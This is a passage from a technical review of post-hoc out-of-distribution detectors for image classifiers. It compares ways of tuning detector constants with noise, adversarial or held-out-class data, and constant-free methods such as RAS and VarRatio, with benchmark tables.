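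Even retraining the same network can change the result. Guglielmo and Masana averaged their CIFAR-10 results over three training runs. With MNIST as the OOD data, SCALE's FPR95 averaged 48.69 percent, with a standard deviation of 18.85 points. The standard deviation was 12.93 points for the plain energy score and 1.36 for nearest-neighbor scoring. If two settings of SCALE were tested on different training runs, a ten-point difference between them on this test would be weak evidence that one setting is better.

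Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) found in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* that details such as the random seed and the split between training and test data can change detectors' results and rankings considerably while leaving the classifier's accuracy the same. Unchanged accuracy after retraining a classifier therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector still works as well. Testing a constant on several training runs would show whether its advantage is larger than this variation.

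Some advantages survive a change of task. ASH's advantage on ImageNet, for example, extends to a wider definition of familiar images, at least on a standard ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana also ran a test in which the ID data include altered versions of familiar images, such as the same classes in a different style, which the detector should still accept. This makes the task much harder, and the energy score's average AUROC on ImageNet falls to 66.67 percent. ASH reached 76.25 percent, the best of any detector in that comparison, and also came first on ImageNet-200.

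Medical images differ more from ImageNet. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 post-hoc detectors in *OpenMIBOOD*, which consists of three medical imaging benchmarks with 14 datasets. They concluded that findings from large natural-image benchmarks do not carry over to medical applications. Both the classifiers and the images differ from those in natural-image benchmarks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a new network from that of new data. But a hospital changes both at once, and would need to evaluate both the choice of detector and the tuned constant on its own classifier.

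## Choosing a constant without OOD data, or having none

A hospital that has to retune a detector for its own classifier may have no OOD images to tune it on. It can generate artificial ones, treat some of its training classes as OOD, or use a detector with no constant to tune.

### Noise and adversarial images

Random noise is the easiest substitute for OOD data to produce. According to Mondal and colleagues, the ReAct and VRA papers tuned their ImageNet detectors on images of Gaussian noise. Mondal and colleagues make their own noise images by drawing each color value of each pixel from a Gaussian with mean 128 and standard deviation σ, then clipping it to the range 0 to 255. They then look for the constant that best separates these images from ID validation images.

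The noise level σ is itself a setting. Mondal and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128, and report that the choice significantly affects detection results. At σ = 32 the cut-off affects almost no values, while at σ = 128 about a third of them end up at exactly 0 or 255.

Hassan and colleagues choose Catalyst's clipping percentile by adding noise to ID validation images and keeping the percentile that best separates the noisy images from the clean ones. They cite ReAct as a precedent, although Mondal and colleagues describe ReAct's tuning images as pure noise. The difference matters because a slightly noisy photograph of a dog is not OOD by OpenOOD's definition, and tuning on such images may make the detector reject inputs that the classifier could classify correctly.

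Adversarial images also start from ID images. The usual recipe, the fast gradient sign method, computes

altered pixel = pixel + ε × (sign of the loss gradient at that pixel)

which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, a pixel of 0.40 becomes 0.41 or 0.39. Mondal and colleagues tried ε values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. They argue that the changes push an image into regions where training data are rare, so that it can stand in for an OOD image. Someone still has to choose ε, as Techapanurak and colleagues objected in 2019.

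The choice between the two surrogates can matter a lot. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the same nearest-neighbor detector reaches an AUROC of 63.79 percent on iNaturalist when k is chosen with noise images and 86.37 percent when it is chosen with adversarial ones. The second result is about as good as this detector gets, since Lee and Kang reached 86.05 percent by choosing k on the test sets themselves. A likely explanation is that noise images lie so far from all the training images that almost any k detects them, so the search has no basis for choosing a good one. On a MobileNet-V2, however, the two surrogates gave nearly identical results, 62.05 and 62.04 percent.

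Mondal and colleagues propose a way to choose the strength without real OOD data. For each strength, they find the best constant and test the detector again on newly generated surrogate images. They then keep the strength with the highest AUROC. The weakness is that each strength poses a different task. If a tuned detector scores 90 percent at σ = 32 and 99 percent at σ = 128, the rule selects σ = 128, but the higher score may only mean that harsher noise is easier to detect. Easy surrogates are also the least useful for tuning, because many constants do well on them.

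### Holding out training classes

The method that Mondal and colleagues favor uses real photographs, taken from the training data. It works as follows:

1. Pick M of the training classes at random and set them aside.
2. Train a new classifier of the same architecture on the remaining classes.
3. Draw tuning sets with equal numbers of images from the remaining classes, as ID data, and from the classes set aside, as OOD data.
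4. Repeat this for several random choices of M classes.
5. Search for the constant with the highest AUROC, averaged over all the new classifiers and tuning sets.
6. Do the same for other values of M, measure each winning constant on newly drawn tuning sets, and keep the value of M with the highest AUROC.
7. Use the resulting constant with the original classifier, which has learned all the classes.

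Averaging the AUROC over different choices of held-out classes keeps one unusual choice from determining the constant. Suppose a ceiling of 1 gives an AUROC of 90 percent with trucks held out and 60 percent with dogs held out, while a ceiling of 2 gives 80 and 76 percent. Someone who held out only trucks would choose the first ceiling, but the second has the higher average, 78 percent compared with 75.

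The method assumes that a constant suited to the retrained classifiers also suits the original. This becomes less likely as M grows, because the retrained classifiers differ more from the original, but a very small M gives little variety in the OOD images. The method also assumes that held-out classes make hard examples, since they come from the same collection as the ID data, and that a detector tuned on hard examples will also handle easy ones.

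The 2018 ensemble detector had already set training classes aside, but it trained its networks to be uncertain about those classes and ran all of them on every test image. Mondal and colleagues use the extra networks only during tuning.

### Gains over artificial images

Mondal and colleagues compared all three kinds of tuning data on OpenOOD. The table gives the average AUROC after tuning on held-out classes, minus the average after tuning on noise or adversarial images, whichever was better in that setup. The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 columns use a ResNet-18.

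| Detector | Constants | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | +0.55 | +1.46 | −0.42 | −0.60 | −0.26 |
| ASH-B | 1 | −1.15 | −0.21 | −1.02 | −0.19 | −0.28 |
| Nearest neighbor | 1 | +0.06 | +0.09 | −0.80 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| VRA+ | 3 | +0.82 | +1.62 | +0.76 | +2.04 | +0.04 |
| PLF | 7 | +1.79 | +0.86 | +5.55 | +1.84 | +0.80 |

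Held-out classes are better in all ten setups for VRA+ and PLF, and worse in all five for ASH-B. Results for ReAct and nearest-neighbor scoring are mixed. Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with many constants can overfit the peculiarities of noise or adversarial changes, and the table fits that explanation. (Their text says that PLF does best with held-out classes on all five ImageNet-1K test sets with the ResNet-50. Their results show this for three, with noise ahead on Textures and OpenImage-O.)

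The comparison is a strict test of held-out classes, because a user can't know in advance which artificial images will work better. Tuning on held-out classes can work far better than tuning on the worse choice. On CIFAR-10, VRA+ averages 89.85 percent after tuning on held-out classes and 74.49 percent after tuning on noise.

Someone who uses ReAct or ASH-B has little reason to retrain dozens of networks. For these two detectors, tuning on adversarial images alone is at most 1.6 points worse than tuning on held-out classes in any setup, and it is often better.

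### Near-OOD gains and far-OOD losses

A harder comparison is with real OOD images. OpenOOD tunes its ImageNet detectors on part of OpenImage-O, which belongs to the far-OOD group. Mondal and colleagues set those results beside their own for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, in AUROC:

| Detector | Near-OOD, OpenImage-O tuning | Near-OOD, held-out classes | Far-OOD, OpenImage-O tuning | Far-OOD, held-out classes |
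|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.38 | 77.44 | 93.67 | 92.64 |
| ASH-B | 78.17 | 78.22 | 95.74 | 95.26 |
| Nearest neighbor | 71.10 | 71.48 | 90.18 | 89.93 |
| VRA+ | 77.75 | 75.29 | 94.89 | 91.85 |
| PLF | 76.82 | 78.08 | 95.27 | 91.90 |

PLF gains 1.26 points on near-OOD data and loses 3.37 on far-OOD data. The other detectors mostly show the same pattern, but more weakly. Across ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, using held-out classes raises the near-OOD result in eight of ten cases, though three of those gains are below 0.1 points. It lowers the far-OOD result in all ten.

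The CIFAR results suggest that this pattern comes from the match between tuning data and test data. For CIFAR, OpenOOD tunes on Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD dataset, so both procedures use images that resemble the ID data, and the pattern disappears. Held-out classes do better in four of ten cases on near-OOD data and in four of ten on far-OOD data.

Part of the far-OOD loss on ImageNet also arises because OpenOOD's procedure is target-tuned for OpenImage-O, one of the three far-OOD test sets. This can't account for all of PLF's loss. Given its far-OOD average after OpenOOD's tuning, PLF must have averaged at least 92.9 percent on iNaturalist and Textures, even if it scored 100 percent on OpenImage-O. After tuning on held-out classes, it averaged 92.4 percent on those two sets.

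The method's second assumption, that tuning on hard examples also works for easy ones, therefore fails for PLF and VRA+. It holds roughly for the detectors with one constant, which lose at most 1.7 points on far-OOD data in any of the four benchmarks. Mondal and colleagues' conclusion that their method works without an appreciable loss in performance is fair for these detectors. VRA+ and PLF gain the most from tuning on held-out classes instead of artificial images, but they also lose the most compared with tuning on real OOD images.

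A user who has some idea of which OOD inputs to expect can weigh the gain on near-OOD inputs against the loss on far-OOD ones. AUROC on a mixture of OOD inputs is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts. With PLF's figures, tuning on held-out classes raises the overall AUROC only if at least 73 percent of the OOD inputs are near-OOD. A company that sorts almonds might meet that threshold if it expects other nuts, but it would not if it expects stones and glass.

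### The cost of retraining and a negative test

The main practical objection is the number of networks to train. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 classifiers for CIFAR-10 (ten random choices for each of five values of M), 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200 and 30 for each ImageNet-1K architecture. On one graphics card, Lee and Kang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in 8 minutes and a much larger Wide ResNet in 57 minutes. At those speeds, 80 runs would take about 11 hours for the small network and 76 hours for the large one. The same classifiers can be used to tune many detectors, but Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed could become prohibitive for tasks such as image segmentation and for large language models.

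Retraining also requires the original training data and recipe, which someone who downloads a finished classifier may not have. The detector is still post-hoc because the classifier in use stays unchanged, but tuning it this way loses much of the convenience that makes post-hoc detectors attractive.

The number of held-out classes is a strength setting, like σ and ε, and the rule for choosing it has the same weakness. For PLF on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, the rule led to 150 held-out classes and an average AUROC of 86.37 percent. The average would have been 87.27 percent with 50 classes and 85.09 percent with 200. On ImageNet-200, the rule led to ten classes for both ASH-B and PLF, the value with the lowest test average of the four tried. The chosen number was always less than one point below the best, so the rule does little harm, but these results are no evidence that it finds the best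 number.

Lee and Kang tested the method on a different constant, the weight α that balances the nearest class distance against the variance of the distances. On CIFAR-100, the tuned detector did worse than their VarRatio, which has no constant, and the chosen α varied by a factor of about ten between random choices of held-out classes. That variation is large enough to matter, since even a fourfold increase lowered AUROC by more than three points in Kim and Yoon's experiment.

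Averaging over many class choices is meant to smooth out such swings, and it seems to have worked well enough for clipping and pruning in Mondal and colleagues' experiments. But α may be harder to transfer between classifiers because it depends on the scale of the distances. Lee and Kang compared two ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training recipe. The ratio of the variance to the nearest distance was 24 in the first and 1,651 in the second, and the best α was 0.076 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Retraining without some of the classes presumably changes the distances much less than a new recipe does, but it could still change the best α. A percentile is less affected because the cut-off computed from it scales with the activations.

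### Scaled cosine similarity

The plain softmax score has no constant, but ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, which improved on it, have several. Techapanurak and colleagues wanted a detector that could compete with those two and still have nothing to tune, so they replaced the classifier's last layer. An ordinary logit depends on the product w · f of a class's weights and the activations, so it grows with the length of f. Their layer uses only the angle between the two vectors:

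cos θ = (w · f) / (length of w × length of f)

With f = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling f to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. When the cosine is the score, large activations alone therefore can't make an image look familiar.

Cosines lie between -1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for a softmax over many classes. The layer therefore multiplies them by a scale s, which it predicts from f for each image. Training fits the weights that predict s together with the rest of the network, so nobody has to set s by hand. The detector uses the highest cosine as its score, without multiplying it by s.

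Techapanurak and colleagues report that this detector beat existing ones by a large margin when those had to be tuned on one OOD dataset and tested on others, and was at least comparable when they could use images from the test dataset. However, it requires a new network, which classifies less accurately. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.97 to 75.65 percent for a DenseNet and from 81.04 to 78.53 percent for a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, both losses were below 0.3 points. A user can avoid the loss by keeping the ordinary network for classification and using the new one only as a detector, but must then run both.

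### RAS: the same activation values for every image

Guglielmo and Masana remove the constant without retraining. Their detector, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), sorts the penultimate activations of each ID image from largest to smallest and averages the values at each rank over all images to get a reference profile. For a new image, RAS replaces each activation with the profile value of the same rank, so the largest activation becomes the largest value in the profile. It then computes the energy score from the new activations.

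In the toy classifier from the beginning, the cat logit is twice the sum of the first two activations and the dog logit is twice the sum of the last two. If the ID data consist of a cat with activations (3, 2, 1, 0) and a dog with (0, 1, 2, 5), the sorted activations are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 5, 2, 1, 0, so the reference profile is 4, 2, 1, 0. A car has activations (0, 2, 9, 1).

| Image | Activations | Highest logit | Activations after RAS | Highest logit after RAS |
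|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 10 | (4, 2, 1, 0) | 12 |
| Dog | (0, 1, 2, 5) | 14 | (0, 1, 2, 4) | 12 |
| Car | (0, 2, 9, 1) | 20 | (0, 2, 4, 1) | 10 |

After RAS, every image has the same four values and only their arrangement differs, so the car's single huge activation no longer counts for more than any other image's largest activation. The car's score falls below the others because its two strongest activations belong to different classes, whereas the cat's two strongest both support one class, as do the dog's.

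The cat and the dog also end up with equal logits, and this narrowing occurs in real networks too. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RAS reduces the gap between the average energy scores of ID and OOD images from 4.85 to 4.39. But the standard deviations shrink proportionally more, from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD images, so the two groups overlap less.

Guglielmo and Masana compared RAS with the plain energy score and six activation-based detectors that they had tuned on OOD data. The table shows RAS beside the best of those seven methods in each setup.

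| Setup | AUROC, RAS | AUROC, best other | FPR95, RAS | FPR95, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.24 | 90.00 (energy) | 40.16 | 48.24 (energy) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 82.09 | 81.52 (ASH-S) | 52.31 | 54.29 (ASH-S) |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 89.51 | 90.51 (ASH-S) | 36.70 | 38.15 (ASH-S) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.55 | 90.42 (SCALE) | 40.92 | 34.02 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 83.78 | 84.27 (ReAct) | 46.87 | 49.01 (ReAct) |
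| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 83.31 | 77.87 (ReAct) | 46.28 | 69.45 (ReAct) |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 84.86 | 80.85 (ReAct) | 45.29 | 64.06 (ReAct) |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 81.48 | 79.12 (ReAct) | 55.19 | 65.23 (DICE) |

Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS wins in all but one setup. This is true for FPR95, but in AUROC it wins in only five of eight. RAS is consistent, though, trailing the best detector by at most 3.87 points, on the ImageNet ResNet-50. SCALE wins there but trails by 25.22 points on EfficientNet-B0. ReAct is the steadiest of the tuned detectors, trailing by at most 5.44 points.

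The loss to SCALE occurs because RAS discards the information that SCALE uses. SCALE's multiplier depends only on the sorted activations, which RAS makes the same for every image. This information helps to separate ID from OOD images on a ResNet-50 with standard training, but it is misleading on CIFAR-10 and many newer networks, where removing it improves detection.

The tuned alternative AdaSCALE keeps more of this information. The better of its two versions has a higher AUROC than RAS in seven of the eight setups, by 0.3 to 5.1 points, but RAS has the lower FPR95 in six. AdaSCALE also needs an extra backward pass for each image. RAS adds about 6 percent to the running time and lowers the ResNet-50's classification accuracy by 0.13 points. It can build its profile from a modest number of unlabeled ID images.

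### VarRatio: a score that ignores scale

Lee and Kang designed VarRatio as a baseline with nothing to tune. With d for an image's squared Mahalanobis distances to the classes, it is

score = ln(nearest d) − ln(variance of d)

and a high score means that the image looks OOD. It replaces α with a logarithm, and the logarithm makes the scale of the distances irrelevant.

In the earlier example, an ID image has distances of 1, 10 and 10, and an OOD image has distances of 4, 10 and 10. The variances are 18 and 8, so the VarRatio scores are −2.89 and −0.69. If every length in feature space doubles, the squared distances become four times as large and their variances 16 times as large. Both scores fall by 1.39, to −4.28 and −2.08, so every image keeps its place in the ranking.

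The version with a constant behaves differently. With α = 0.1, the scores (nearest distance minus α times the variance) are −0.8 and 3.2 before the change, and −24.8 and 3.2 after it. Dividing the latter by four to return to the original units gives −6.2 and 0.8, the same scores that α = 0.4 would have given before the change. Changing the scale therefore has the same effect as changing α, so a value published for one network can be wrong for another.

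Another remedy is to keep the constant but publish it as a unit-free value. Lee and Kang multiplied the α that Kim and Yoon recommend by the network's typical ratio of variance to nearest distance, then converted the result back for each of 11 ImageNet networks. The average AUROC was 89.03 percent, practically equal to VarRatio's 89.08. When they instead chose the unit-free value on ten networks and applied it to the eleventh, the average was 88.88 percent, and the worst result was 2.36 points below VarRatio's. A unit-free constant can therefore carry over fairly well to other networks, but in this case it did no better than VarRatio, which has no constant.

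VarRatio beat the energy score on ten of the 11 ImageNet networks. The exception was MobileNetV3-Large, where VarRatio scored 81.45 percent and the energy score 82.86. That was VarRatio's lowest result on any network, while the energy score's lowest was 52.52 percent. For someone who can't test a detector before using it, the lowest result may matter more than the average. VarRatio is weaker on OOD data that closely resemble the ID data. With the original ResNet-50, it scored 70.25 percent on SSB-hard, below the energy score's 72.07, although it led by 12 points on Textures.

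The two papers' results can be compared with some caution, because their energy scores are close on four networks they share. The SCALE results come from Guglielmo and Masana, who tuned the method on OOD data. All figures are average AUROC.

| Network | Energy, Guglielmo and Masana | Energy, Lee and Kang | SCALE, tuned | RAS | VarRatio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.03 | 83.62 | 90.42 | 86.55 | 88.18 |
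| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 59.36 | 57.40 | 65.22 | 84.86 | 88.66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 72.35 | 71.95 | 68.64 | 81.48 | 88.51 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.15 | 80.32 | 81.29 | 82.09 | 81.61 |

VarRatio is the most consistent of the three on ImageNet. Unlike RAS, however, it needs labeled training data to compute the class averages and the spread. Neither detector matches tuned SCALE on the ResNet-50.

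### Choices that remain without a constant

A detector with no constant still depends on design choices, such as which layer to read, which score to compute and which formula to use. Like hyperparameters, these choices affect the results, but the designers make them once for all networks and datasets.

The most visible choice in VarRatio is the exponent β, which multiplies the second logarithm. Any β leaves the ranking independent of scale, so this property does not single out β = 1, and the units cancel only at β = 1/2. Lee and Kang tried a range of exponents on the test sets. Average AUROC on ImageNet was 87.34 percent with β = 0 (the nearest distance alone), 88.59 with β = 1/2 and 89.08 with β = 1. They then searched for the best exponent for each network, together with a second constant inside the logarithm, and reached an average of 89.63. Even this test-tuned search gained only 0.54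 points on average and 1.64 at most, so fixing the exponent at 1 lowers AUROC only slightly. A lucky choice of exponent could therefore explain only a small part of VarRatio's lead over the other detectors.

RAS leaves open which score to compute from the replaced activations. Guglielmo and Masana report a consistent improvement with three different scores, but their results include an exception:

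| ID dataset | Energy with RAS | GEN with RAS | ViM without RAS | ViM with RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.24 | 90.61 | 90.61 | 91.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.09 | 82.47 | 75.26 | 75.28 |
| ImageNet-200 | 89.51 | 89.03 | 82.86 | 83.47 |
| ImageNet | 86.55 | 85.89 | 84.29 | 82.47 |

The best score to pair with RAS is ViM on CIFAR-10, GEN on CIFAR-100 and the energy score on the two ImageNet datasets. A user who chooses between them by comparing results on OOD images is tuning again, and GEN and ViM also have their own constants.

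RAS also requires a choice of shift direction. It can lower activations that exceed the profile, raise those that fall short of it, or do both. Doing both works best on three of the four main datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it improves on the energy score by only 0.20 points, compared with 1.53 for lowering alone. Guglielmo and Masana also applied RAS to each layer in turn and found that another layer clearly outperformed the penultimate one only on CIFAR-10.

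The design choices in scaled cosine similarity concern training. Techapanurak and colleagues use one final layer where related face recognition methods use two, predict the scale s from the activations, and exempt the last layer from the usual penalty on large weights. They justify all three choices by better results in their experiments.

Hassan and colleagues tuned Catalyst's constant, a clipping percentile, on surrogate data instead of real OOD images, but the evidence for the rest of the design comes from OOD benchmarks. They rejected the median as a channel statistic because it worsened results on every benchmark, and entropy because it helped on some networks but not others. They also compared layers by how much ID and OOD data overlapped in each.

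A few such decisions, shared by every network and dataset, cannot fit the test images nearly as closely as a constant chosen separately for each network. But they can still favor the kinds of OOD data in the benchmark and the networks that researchers usually test. Removing the constant does not remove this bias, and detecting it requires testing on OOD datasets and networks that were not used to design the method.
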